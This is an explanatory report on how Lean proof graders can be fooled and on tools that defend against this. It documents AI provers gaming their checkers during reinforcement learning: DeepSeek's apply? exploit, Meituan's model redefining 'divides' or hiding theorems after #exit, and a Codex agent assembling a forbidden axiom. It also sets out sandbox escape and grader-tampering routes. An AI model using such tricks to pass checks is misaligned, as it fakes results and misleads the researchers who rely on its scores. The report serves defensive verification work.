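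The tactic `native_decide` speeds up proof by computation. It takes the program that checks whether a statement is true, compiles it to machine code, and runs it directly. If the program returns "true", Lean records the result through an axiom, and the kernel accepts it without repeating the calculation. A grader that looks only for errors and placeholders will pass the proof, even though the result now depends on the compiler as well as the kernel.

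The trusted base grows further because Lean lets authors attach a faster implementation to a definition. The kernel uses the original definition, but the compiled program runs the replacement. Suppose that for some input the definition gives 0 and the replacement gives 1. An author could use the kernel to prove that the value is 0 and native evaluation to prove that it is 1, which together yield `False`. Lean's developers have vetted the replacements in the standard library, but a submission can add its own. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that such replacements and compiler bugs have both led to proofs of `False`, and they recommend that graders ban `native_decide` or restrict it carefully.

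Up to Lean 4.28, every proof of this kind listed the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. According to Lean's manual, version 4.29 replaced it with a separate axiom for each calculation. A grader that bans only the old name will miss the new axioms, but one that permits only the three standard axioms will catch them. Readers can also now see which calculations a theorem relies on without proof and repeat them with other software.

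Many honest proofs use native evaluation. The manual describes it as generally trustworthy inside vetted tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers. A 2026 number theory paper, *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, has six theorems whose axiom reports each list the three standard axioms and "one axiom of a computation", which fits the new system. For one calculation, the paper reports that all 262,144 entries in the table computed in Lean match a reference table. This is good evidence that the calculation is right, but a strict grader would still reject all six theorems.

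For benchmarks and training, banning the extra axiom seems the better choice. A ban rejects a few valid solutions, but without one, a model that learns to exploit the compiler could earn rewards on any problem. A mathematician who wants to know whether a new theorem is true may reasonably accept the axiom and have someone check the calculation separately.

### Altered statements, definitions and notation

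A solution file may state a different theorem from the one assigned. A naive grader checks only the theorem's name, so it misses the change. A slightly better grader compares the text of the theorem line, but that text can stay the same while its meaning changes.

An extra hypothesis, like the `h` in the first section that assumed n ≤ n·n, changes the text of the statement, but a changed definition may not. Suppose the challenge file defines a "dominated" number as one that is no larger than its square and asks for a proof that every natural number is dominated. A solution file could repeat the theorem exactly but define "dominated" as a property that everything has, which would make the proof trivial.

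A submission can also pass by changing what the theorem's notation means. Lean lets a file redefine a symbol, so `≤` could stand for a relation that always holds. A file can also supply a new instance, the record that tells Lean which ordering or multiplication to use for a type. In both cases a reader sees `n ≤ n * n` while the kernel checks a different claim.

None of these changes adds an axiom, so the axiom report stays clean. In a commentary on AIX Global Innovations' Millennium Prize claims, PostQuantum calls the clean reports that AIX emphasizes "true and irrelevant" because they leave out ordinary premises written into a theorem. For example, a theorem that assumes P and concludes P has a clean report.

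To close the gap, the grader has to compile its own challenge file and compare its statement with the submission's after Lean has expanded all notation and filled in everything implicit. It must also compare every definition the statements use. Comparator and SafeVerify do this. LeanParanoia works without a trusted challenge file and, according to its documentation, cannot guarantee complete soundness. The comparison should use Lean's internal terms, because printing a statement may apply the same altered notation that misled the reader.

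### Theorems that bypass the kernel

Lean stores accepted declarations in a database called the environment. A theorem normally enters it only after the kernel has checked the proof. However, Lean's low-level functions let a program add a theorem without this check, and a debugging option turns off the kernel's type checker.

The naive grader finds the theorem in the environment and no error message. An axiom report wouldn't expose the problem, because the command collects the axioms a proof term uses but does not check the term again. A nonsensical term that uses no axioms would produce the same line for `le_square` as the genuine proof did.

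The remedy is to recheck every stored declaration in a fresh run of the kernel. Lean's tool for this, `lean4checker`, reads the compiled files and replays their declarations. The `--fresh` option rechecks imported libraries too; users who trust those libraries can omit it to save time. According to Lean's manual, replay also catches accidental bugs in how Lean manages the environment, such as errors from processing several proofs in parallel. Rocq's `rocqchk` similarly rechecks compiled Rocq files.

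Replay with lean4checker is also vulnerable to a deliberately corrupted file, because lean4checker assumes that the compiled files have a valid structure. A safer procedure exports the proof to a simple text format and has the checker validate the format before checking any proof.

### Code that runs during compilation

Compiling a Lean file runs the programs it contains. A tactic can read and write files or start other software, like any other program on the same computer. Isabelle theories can also contain executable code, and Rocq can load plugins. Anyone who compiles an unreviewed AI submission is therefore running code the model wrote.

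This undermines all the checks described so far if the grader runs them in the same environment as the submission. The submission could print a fake axiom report, replace lean4checker with a program that always reports success, alter the compiled copy of Mathlib, or change the file where the grader stores its scores. The naive grader looks only at the output, which the submission controls. Lean's manual warns that once a malicious file has compromised the user's system, "no further meaningful checks are possible".

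The grader therefore has to compile the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach, and check the proof outside it. The grader takes just an exported proof out of the sandbox. This export contains only data, so the checker can read it without running any of the submission's code. Mint reported that the Lean and Mathlib organizations examined the Riemann hypothesis proof in this exported form. The sandbox then becomes part of the trusted base, because code that escaped it could again make a submission pass without proving the theorem.

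### Tricks and declared assumptions

An author may add an extra axiom in good faith. Mathematicians often prove that one statement follows from another, and they routinely cite published theorems without proving them again. A grader needs to know whether the author disclosed the assumption, whether there is good reason to believe it, and whether the task allows it. The axiom `shortcut` in the first section would fail even with full disclosure because it assumes the answer. A benchmark should normally allow no extra assumptions, even well-supported ones, because otherwise different models could assume different amounts.

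An author can also write an assumption as a hypothesis of the theorem instead of declaring an axiom. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) does this with three facts that Mathlib lacks. One comes from a known theorem, and the other two follow from the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The axiom reports for all 110 of the paper's theorems list only the standard axioms, although some of them are conditional. The paper explains this, but a reader who saw only the reports would miss it.

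Declaring an axiom and adding a hypothesis have almost the same logical content. If an author can prove T after declaring A as an axiom, she can usually prove "A implies T" without the axiom. A grader has to check the axiom report for declared axioms and the theorem's statement for added hypotheses, because neither lists both.

An author can also leave a step outside Lean, where neither inspection will find it. *Non-Pseudo-Arithmetic Hyperbolic 4-Manifolds* (2026) proves facts about three matrices in Lean, but connects these matrices to the geometric objects in its title with an ordinary written argument. One section of the paper states exactly what a successful build establishes, and other authors would do well to include a similar section.

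A more prominent case came on 29 November 2026, nine days after the Riemann hypothesis proof, when Axiom Math, the company behind AxiomProver, announced an extension to Dedekind zeta functions. These are counterparts of the Riemann zeta function for number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. The company claims that for two large families of fields, these functions have no zeros with real part greater than 1/2.

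The company's paper, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), confirms that the Lean proof is conditional. Its abstract lists three results from the literature that are "used and not reproved": the averaged Colmez formula and two theorems on the Brumer–Stark conjecture. The company formalized only the deduction of its main theorems from these results.

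The abstract leaves open whether the three results enter Lean as axioms or as hypotheses. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *仅隔9天，AI再破全实域广义黎曼猜想！00后华人带队再辟菲奖难题新路* (2026), says that a file called `external.lean` declares them as axioms and that the code contains no other gaps. According to Root.cz, an independent check published on 30 November found that the code builds and uses exactly three declared external axioms. By contrast, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that the five main theorems of the original Riemann hypothesis proof rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

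A grader that permits only standard axioms would reject Axiom Math's extension because the extension assumes published theorems. The grader would be right to reject it as an unconditional formal proof, but the rejection would not mean that the theorem was false or that the company, which disclosed the assumptions, had cheated.

Inc. Russia reported that specialists still had to check whether the three axioms faithfully express the published theorems, and Root.cz also described this comparison as unfinished. If an axiom omits even one condition from the published theorem, it may be false, and it might then be possible to prove any statement in Lean.

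Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a page of formally stated conjectures, deliberately leaves out the extended Riemann hypothesis. When Google DeepMind wrote the page, Mathlib defined the Dedekind zeta function by an infinite series that converges only for some inputs. For many other inputs, Lean assigned the value 0 by default, which created zeros that the actual function does not have. These zeros made the obvious formal version of the conjecture provably false. Anyone who had declared it as an axiom could have proved `False`, even though the conjecture as mathematicians understand it may well be true.

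Axiom Math says it will soon formalize the three cited results as well. If it succeeds, the kernel will check their proofs, and the verdict will no longer depend on how accurately someone copied the results into Lean.

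## Provers trained against a checker that has loopholes

When a laboratory uses a checker only to evaluate a model, a loophole affects the score as often as the model happens to hit it. Reinforcement learning also uses the checker's verdicts to update the model, so a loophole that the model rarely hits at first can become its usual way of passing. This has happened to provers from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Meituan.

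### How a rare false accept becomes common

The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, so an accepted exploit earns as much as a proof.

Suppose a loophole works on every problem and the model tries it once in 1,000 attempts. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) On easy problems, honest proofs earn most of the reward. On problems that are too hard for the model, honest attempts earn nothing, so training can reinforce only the exploit. If each round of training triples the odds that the model tries the exploit on a hard problem, its share grows quickly:

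| Rounds of training | Attempts on hard problems that pass through the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 8 | 87% |

After eight rounds of training, the model still can't prove any of the hard problems, but it passes the checker 87% of the time. Without training, its pass rate would have stayed at 0.1%.

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at a problem and scores each one relative to the rest of its group. In the standard version, if a share p of the group passes, each passing attempt gets a score of √((1 − p)/p). When 16 of 32 attempts pass, that score is 1. When only one passes, it is √31, or about 5.6. A high score for a rare success makes sense when the attempt is a valid proof of a hard problem, but a lone attempt that passes by exploiting a loophole in the checker gets the same score.

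The model has to hit the exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 proofs, in every iteration. At that rate, an exploit the model tries once in 10,000 attempts appears about four times in five iterations.

### The `apply?` defect and DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalized Putnam problems. The small model solved 13 that the large one missed, which brought the total to 62. Ren and colleagues discussed this surprising result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

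At least part of this skill came from the `apply?` defect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce two of the small model's faulty proofs. In one, the task is to prove that if an n × n matrix of 1s and −1s has mutually orthogonal rows and contains an a × b block of 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model rewrites ab and n as cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and leaves the inequality between them to `apply?`. That inequality is the theorem itself, so the proof contains no argument for it.

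The detour through cardinals supplied the mismatch between universe levels that the defect required. `apply?` filled the gap with a "synthetic" `sorry`. Lean normally inserts this kind of placeholder after reporting an error, then suppresses further errors that involve the placeholder because they are probably consequences of the first. Here `apply?` had reported no error, so the mismatch that Lean suppressed was the only real error. Lean also abandoned the theorem before the step that warns about placeholders. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reproduced the behaviour in Lean 4.9.0 with a two-line "proof" of `False`, and his editor showed no errors or warnings.

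Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the defect affected versions of Lean before 4.20.0, and they cite the code change that fixed it. This is compatible with Vamshi and Yang (2026), who in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* associate the defect with Lean 4.9.0, the version in which DeepSeek's model and Zhu ran into it.

Vamshi and Yang also say that the behaviour persists in Lean 4.15.0. That version is within the affected range, but their example seems to show a different problem. Lean did store the theorem, and the axiom report listed `sorryAx`. Because the example involves only natural numbers, a universe mismatch probably wasn't the cause. More likely, `apply?` left an ordinary placeholder, and the grader missed it by searching the source for the word `sorry`.

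According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the defect invalidated at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs, one on miniF2F and two by the small model on PutnamBench. *LeanTree* (2025) identifies the same two PutnamBench proofs as incorrect and suggests that the small model had learned to exploit `apply?` while the large one had not. This would help explain how the small model beat the large one, which is almost a hundred times its size, on problems about cardinals.

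Three is a minimum, so it is unclear how many of the small model's 13 extra solutions remain valid. The total falls from 62 to at most 60. Each proof adds only 0.4 percentage points to the score on the 244-problem test half of miniF2F. Vamshi and Yang note that DeepSeek's own report documents the exploit.

LeanTree, a tool for proof search, now bans `apply?` by default. This fixes the immediate problem, but another tactic could leave a placeholder in the same way. A more general fix is to require that the theorem exists in Lean's environment after compilation and then to read its axiom report. The first check catches DeepSeek's faulty proofs, since Lean never stored those theorems, and the second catches the kind that Vamshi and Yang found.

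Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the `apply?` defect as one Comparator does not address. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because a tool that compares the submitted theorem with the challenge should reject a file that lacks the theorem.

### The editable context in LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report by Meituan's LongCat team on a prover with 560 billion parameters, describes the clearest case of a loophole taking over training. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed jumped. The team attributed this to the existing open-source evaluation code, which checked only that the file compiled and that the target theorem still had the right statement. The model could write anything around the theorem.

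The team found nine kinds of cheating by the model. Several, such as adding axioms, match the classes in the previous section, but others are less obvious. For example, the command `#exit` makes Lean stop reading the file, so Lean never checks a theorem placed after it. The command `variable` can add a contradictory premise to a theorem without changing the line that states it.

The team illustrates the tricks with a 2025 Putnam problem about a non-empty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, and the question is whether S must contain every positive integer. One fake proof leaves the theorem's text unchanged but redefines "divides" beforehand so that every number divides every other. Because S is non-empty, it then contains every positive integer.

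The team wrote a parser that compares the structure of the submitted file with that of the original problem, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. It then had an exploiting version of the model (step 100) and a repaired version (step 96) write proofs for 1,024 training cases. Each row of the table adds a check to those above it:

| Checks applied | Exploiting model | Repaired model |
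|---|---|---|
| The file compiles as a complete proof | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The surrounding file passes the new parser | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Comparing the target theorem caught only 4 of the exploiting model's submissions, but the new parser caught another 713. If the parser is right, about 71% of the proofs that the old grader accepted were fake. The repair lowered the model's score by 29 percentage points under the old grader but raised it by 21 points under the new one, because the repaired model wrote many more valid proofs. So besides inflating the score, the exploit had probably displaced valid proofs.

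After the repair, 702 of the model's proofs passed the first two checks, but the parser still rejected 203 of them. The model may have learned some tricks before step 80, or the parser may reject harmless additions, but the totals do not distinguish these explanations.

All these figures come from Meituan, which trained the model, wrote the parser and used the parser to decide which proofs counted as valid. It has released the model and the parser, so other researchers can repeat the comparison, preferably with a different checker.

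The parser examines the source text, not the compiled theorem, and its list of nine forms of cheating does not include `native_decide`. One of the team's published proof sketches uses this tactic to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. A strict grader would reject the finished proof for its extra axiom, although that step would be easy to replace. The list also omits `apply?`, even though the team's checking server ran Lean 4.15, which had the `apply?` defect.

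A recheck with a stricter grader could lower Meituan's published results of 97.1% on miniF2F's test set and 41.5% on PutnamBench, although none of this shows that fake proofs remain in them. The recheck would also have to account for changes to the problem statements, because the team replaced some official statements it considered faulty with versions written by its own model.

### Search with a fixed model

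A loophole can inflate a score even when the model does not learn from it. Provers usually make many attempts at each problem, and one accepted proof is enough for the problem to count as solved. If each attempt had a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of using the loophole, the chance that at least one attempt would use it is about 3% in 32 attempts and 64% in 1,024.

Vamshi and Yang studied this situation with models whose parameters stayed fixed. They compared ordinary repeated attempts with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more of its attempts on lines of reasoning that have done well so far. Their search works as follows:

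1. The model proposes several possible next steps for a proof, written in ordinary language, and these become branches of a tree.
2. For each branch, it writes complete Lean proofs.
3. The branch earns the share of these proofs that compile without `sorry`, plus a rating from a model that acts as a critic.
4. The search adds this reward to the earlier steps that led to the branch and then chooses where to continue. It favours branches with a high average reward, but gives some preference to those it has rarely tried.

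When the checker accepts an exploit during proof search, the value of that branch rises, and the search may make more attempts there. Unlike in training, this effect ends when the search moves to the next problem.

Vamshi and Yang ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`. For the small DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems, the results changed considerably:

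| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Repeated attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Their main comparison still held, since tree search solved more problems than repeated attempts at both budgets. However, the benefit of more repeated attempts almost disappeared, because going from 32 attempts to 128 appeared to add five solutions but really added one.

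At 128 attempts, the audit removed about the same share of solutions from both methods, so the table gives little evidence that tree search made exploits more common among the accepted proofs, and Vamshi and Yang do not claim that it did. The gap was larger at 32 attempts, but they ran each PutnamBench configuration only once, so that difference could be due to chance.

The same model's miniF2F score held up much better. Vamshi and Yang measured 75.2% with 32 attempts per problem and found no successful proof that relied on `sorryAx`. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* quotes an earlier external figure of 75.6% for the same number of attempts. The agreement is only rough evidence because Vamshi and Yang used different prompts and a newer version of Lean than DeepSeek did.

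Their audit also covers less than the paper's call for "kernel-level proof auditing" suggests. They removed only proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, so a proof that relied on a changed definition would have stayed in the audited count.

### How likely a prover is to find the loophole

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Ammanamanchi and colleagues' conclusion that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Vamshi and Yang tested two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a small version of Kimina-Prover, on four benchmarks and found no successful proofs that depended on `sorryAx`. If *LeanTree*'s explanation is right, DeepSeek's large model missed the `apply?` trick too. Even when a loophole would increase reward, the model has to find it and may not know enough of the surrounding mathematics to use it. On one set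 of 200 physics problems, DeepSeek's small model tried the known pattern on only one, and none of the attempts that used it compiled.

A developer can't rely on this luck, particularly in long training runs that sample millions of proofs. A sudden jump in the pass rate, like the one Meituan saw, is a warning, but an exploit that spreads slowly would look like ordinary progress. It is safer to include the strict checks in the reward from the start and to evaluate the trained model with a second checker that wasn't used in training. Training reinforces whatever the first checker accepts, including invalid proofs it wrongly passes, and the same checker would pass those proofs again in evaluation.

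In benchmark files, an unproved statement usually ends with `sorry`, which lets later code cite the statement as if it were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using Lean's `proof_wanted` command instead, which records the statement without making it available as a theorem.

Models that can write general software may also find loopholes more readily than specialized provers do. FormalQualBench, another Lean benchmark, reports that a Codex agent (OpenAI's coding tool) assembled a forbidden axiom through metaprogramming, which is writing code that generates Lean code. Comparator caught it. This too is the benchmark developers' own account, and one incident does not show how often such agents try to cheat.

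## Checking an untrusted proof step by step, with the Riemann hypothesis proof as the example

No single check catches every trick described so far, so a careful grader runs several in a fixed order. Lean's reference manual describes four levels of checking, from glancing at the editor to a full procedure for hostile submissions. Mathematicians needed the strictest level in November 2026 for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with the company's model Claude.

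### The four levels of checking

Each level in the table keeps the protection of the earlier ones and adds to it:

| Level | What it newly catches | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double tick in the editor | A gap or `sorry` in the theorem's own proof; faulty tactics | The authors of all imported files, including any axioms they declared |
| `#print axioms` | A `sorry` in a lemma; added axioms | The honesty of those authors |
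| `lean4checker --fresh` | Theorems that bypassed the kernel; errors in how Lean keeps track of its results | That nobody corrupted the compiled files, took over the computer or changed what the statement means |
| Comparator with a second kernel | Altered statements; hostile code; a bug in only one of the kernels | The challenge file, the sandbox and Comparator itself |

A build that finishes without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the tick, so a grader that only compiles the file is at the lowest level. The manual recommends the third level for the automatic tests a project runs after every change, partly to deter simple attacks.

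The first three levels check whatever theorem the submitted file contains. The fake solution from the first section, which added the hypothesis `h : n ≤ n * n` and then cited it, gets the double tick, has a clean axiom report, and passes lean4checker, because it is a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Only the fourth level compares the submitted theorem with the one the grader asked for.

### How Comparator works

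The Lean FRO wrote Comparator for the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a series of competitions in which AI systems solve mathematics problems on the website Kaggle. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in the registry of Lean packages, the grader supplies a challenge file with the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. A short configuration file tells Comparator what to check. For the theorem n ≤ n·n it would be:

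```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["le_square"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator then works through these steps:

1. It compiles the challenge file in a sandbox called landrun. Code in the sandbox can read the whole file system but can write only to the system's device directory and to the project's `.lake` directory, which holds compiled files.
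2. It runs a second program, lean4export, which turns the compiled challenge into a plain list of declarations. In this step the sandbox blocks writing to `.lake` as well.
3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It takes each theorem named in the configuration and checks that the statement, and every declaration the statement uses, is the same in both exports. For `le_square`, that includes the natural numbers, their multiplication and ordering, and whatever those definitions use in turn. Comparator also compares the built-in declarations that the kernel treats specially.
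5. It collects the axioms behind each of these theorems in the solution and rejects any that the configuration does not permit.
6. It replays the solution's declarations through Lean's kernel and, if the grader has switched this on, through nanoda.

The fake proof with the hypothesis `h` and a solution that redefines `≤` both fail at step 4. The declared axiom `shortcut` fails at step 5. A nonsensical proof term that a program inserted into the environment fails at step 6.

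The `.lake` directory usually contains the compiled copy of Mathlib, so a hostile solution could tamper with Mathlib while the solution is being compiled. The order of the steps matters because Comparator exports the challenge before this can happen. A changed definition would therefore cause a mismatch at step 4 if the statement used it, and a fake lemma would fail at step 6.

Comparator works from exports because Lean loads its compiled files straight into memory and follows the pointers inside them, so a doctored file could corrupt the program that reads it.

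Lean's kernel runs inside Comparator's process. The developers argue that this is safe because the worst an exploit could do is make the kernel accept a bad proof, which it could also do in a separate process. Their argument seems weaker when nanoda is enabled. An exploit that corrupts memory, as the counter overflow of summer 2026 allowed, might change Comparator's final verdict as well as the kernel's, so Comparator could accept a proof that nanoda had rejected.

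### What Comparator assumes

The developers promise a correct verdict only under these conditions:

- The grader controls or trusts everything the challenge file imports, as well as the project's build settings.
- Nobody has compiled the solution, or any other hostile file, in the same place beforehand.
- Comparator can find the genuine landrun and lean4export programs.
- landrun works on the grader's system, and the solution cannot escape from it.
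- Lean's kernel is correct or, with nanoda on, at least one of the two kernels is.
- Comparator does not run under a privileged account.

The manual adds that Lean's logic must be consistent and that Comparator's own code must be correct. landrun depends on the operating system and the hardware. The recommended launch command works around a vulnerability that Linux 7.1 is due to fix.

Graders can easily break the second condition by accident if they compile every submission first to discard those with errors, then run the slow strict check on the rest. The first compilation runs the submission's code without protection, and that code could rewrite the challenge file so that Comparator checks for a different theorem. A grader who wants a quick first pass should run it on a separate machine.

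Because the sandbox has read access, a tactic in the solution could also find and copy a reference proof if the grader keeps one on the same computer. Comparator would correctly accept the copied proof, since it is valid, but the score would no longer measure the model's ability.

The grader can avoid relying on landrun by building the solution elsewhere, for instance on a computer that she wipes afterwards, and bringing over only the compiled directory. Comparator then skips the build and goes on to the export.

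### Problems that ask for an answer

Some problems require an object as well as a proof, such as "find the largest n for which this holds". The challenge file then contains a definition with a `sorry` where the answer should go, and Comparator lets the solution fill it in. Comparator checks the answer's name and type, the axioms it uses and whether the kernel accepts it, but not whether it answers the question.

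Comparator's page on Reservoir uses the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate the problem. The challenge leaves a proposition P open, and the solver must define P and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answer is P = "true" or P = "false", but a solver can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. The developers therefore require an additional check, possibly by a person, on every answer of this kind.

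Axiom Math, which runs its own checking service, hasn't solved this problem either. *verify_proof*, the service's documentation, explains that what counts as a proper closed-form answer is ambiguous and perhaps a philosophical question. The service has a better option for true-or-false questions. The grader states the conjecture and asks the tool to accept a proof of either the statement or its negation, so the solver has no definition to fill in.

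### Two faster tools

The open-source script SafeVerify compares two compiled files, the grader's target and the submission. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it replays both through the kernel, checks that every declaration in the target appears in the submission with the same type, and permits only the three standard axioms. PutnamBench's maintainers have used it to verify some solutions on their leaderboard. It would have caught DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs, because Lean never stored those theorems and SafeVerify treats a missing declaration as an error.

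Axiom Math's verify_proof takes two source texts and returns a verdict over the internet. It compares statements and axioms but relies on Lean's environment behaving correctly, so a creative adversary can fool it with metaprogramming. The company does not plan to change this because other tools handle hostile submissions, and it recommends also using them to check untrusted code.

| | Comparator | SafeVerify | verify_proof |
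|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the statement with the grader's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandboxes the build | Yes | No, the grader has to | Not against hostile metaprograms |
| Replays declarations through the kernel | The solution and its imports | The submitted file only | No separate replay |
| Offers a second kernel | nanoda | No | No |
| Handles a proof spread over many files | Yes | Rechecks only the file it is given | No, it takes one text |

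The last row makes a big difference for large proofs. If someone gave SafeVerify the final file of Alpöge's library, it would recheck the declarations in that file and accept the other 175,186 without rechecking them. The user can modify the script to replay imports too, but this would make it slower.

SafeVerify also lets solvers change some definitions that are already complete. Suppose the target file contains a complete function g that calls a function f, and the solver has to write f. SafeVerify treats g as unfinished because it depends on a `sorry`, so it lets the solver change g as well. A theorem about g could then mean something else. The developers suggest writing g so that it takes f as an input.

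None of the three developers publishes timings that allow a direct comparison, but an estimate shows why speed matters. If DeepSeek had rechecked all of Mathlib for each of the 8,192 proofs in a training iteration, the official kernel would have taken about 4,600 hours of computing time, and the fastest checker in the Lean Kernel Arena would still have taken 143 hours.

A lab can avoid most of this work by checking Mathlib once, storing that copy where submissions cannot change it, and replaying only the new declarations. This seems best for training. The model's own lemmas get a full check, and the lab can still run a sample of accepted proofs through Comparator to look for exploits that the fast check misses.

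### When a checker rejects a valid proof

The developers of these tools publish no false-reject rates either, but their documentation reveals several causes.

By default, verify_proof unfolds definitions before it compares statements. In Lean, `n * n ≥ n` is an abbreviation for `n ≤ n * n`, so the two look different but match once Lean unfolds the abbreviation. A user can turn off unfolding to save time, but Axiom Math notes that the faster comparison may very rarely reject a valid proof.

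Native evaluation is a more common cause. SafeVerify rejects every proof that uses `native_decide`, and its developers point to a separate tool that tries to replace such steps with explicit proofs. By default, `verify_proof` rejects even the vetted tactic `bv_decide`.

Axiom Math lets users permit the axioms of `native_decide` by matching a pattern in their names. The company advises against using this option on untrusted code. A submission could declare n ≤ n·n as an axiom, give it a name that fits the pattern, and pass.

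Imports and time limits can also cause false rejects. By default, verify_proof ignores the solution's imports and substitutes its own standard set, which lets it reuse an environment it has already loaded. A proof that needs another library will then fail. The service stops after 120 seconds unless the user asks for longer, and never runs beyond 15 minutes.

New versions of Lean come out often, and a proof that compiles under one version may fail under the next because someone has renamed a lemma or a tactic behaves differently. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide to sharing a proof, explains that a Lean project contains files that fix the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, so that others can compile the same code. The grader's tools have to match those versions as well. Comparator needs a lean4export version compatible with the project's Lean version, and SafeVerify's developers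 maintain separate branches for older provers, such as Lean 4.9.0 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Lean 4.15.0 for Kimina-Prover.

These older branches avoid false rejects but may bring back false accepts. A replay under Lean 4.9.0 uses that version's kernel, including any bugs the developers have since fixed. This risk is small for a benchmark score from 2025, but anyone proving a new theorem should move the proof to a current version.

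### Matching the Riemann hypothesis proof to the right statement

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as a four-page note and 14 compressed archives of Lean code. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge wrote in the note, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he and Claude had formalized the arguments "without assumptions". Because nobody had reviewed the AI-written code, the manual's strictest level applied.

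The challenge file for this theorem is very short. AIM, the American Institute of Mathematics, hosts a list of open problems in Lean that includes it:

```lean
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

All the substance is in Mathlib's definition of `RiemannHypothesis`. A comparison tool therefore has to check that definition and every definition it depends on, including those of the zeta function and the complex numbers.

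The Lean and Mathlib communities did this with two independent tools and found that the theorem matches Mathlib's standard definition, according to reports on their joint statement by unwire.hk and ASCII.jp (*Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か 167年来の超難問、数学史を揺るがす可能性*). Loeffler and Stoll had published their formal statement the year before, so neither Alpöge nor Claude influenced its wording.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extended the comparison to all five main theorems. They include a generalized Riemann hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, variants of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in arithmetic progressions. The result does not cover the wider classes of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the same pattern.

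HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also examined whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This helps test Mathlib's definition, because if it were accidentally too weak, at least some of those statements should not follow from it.

### Who checked the original proof

On 21 November, the day after the release, the two communities certified the proof in their joint statement. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library's development, endorsed it.

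Dozens of people had compiled the library without errors by then. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, which relies on the Associated Press, reports that they all obtained the same proof file. If hostile code had altered the output on one person's computer, that copy should have differed from the rest. The comparison can't rule out code that acts the same way on every computer, so the communities checked the exported proof separately from the source files.

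The Mint account of the joint statement lists the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and third-party checkers in several programming languages. Sutherland's public log covers much of the same ground in more detail. Press reports by unwire.hk and HeadTopics, iXBT.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* together give this picture of his checks around 22 November:

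| Check | State |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | Finished without errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Rebuild the project on an isolated machine without a network | Same proof file, byte for byte (over 61.5 billion bytes) |
| Compare the five statements, with two tools | All match |
| Run nanoda on the full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
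| Run con-leche on the full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| Run lean4lean on every module | Accepted, five of them after a second attempt |
| Run the official kernel on every module | Accepted |
| Run the official kernel on the full export | Still running |
| Run an end-to-end check | Still running |

The five modules that needed a second attempt had been falsely rejected because they reached lean4lean's limit on computation steps. They passed after Sutherland raised the limit. An automatic grader that could not raise the limit would have rejected the entire proof because of five modules out of 175,187.

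The reported time for con-leche looks too short. In the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche takes 17 minutes to check Mathlib. Alpöge's library is about seven times as long, so checking it should take roughly two hours. Sutherland may have used many processors at once, or the press report may have the figure wrong.

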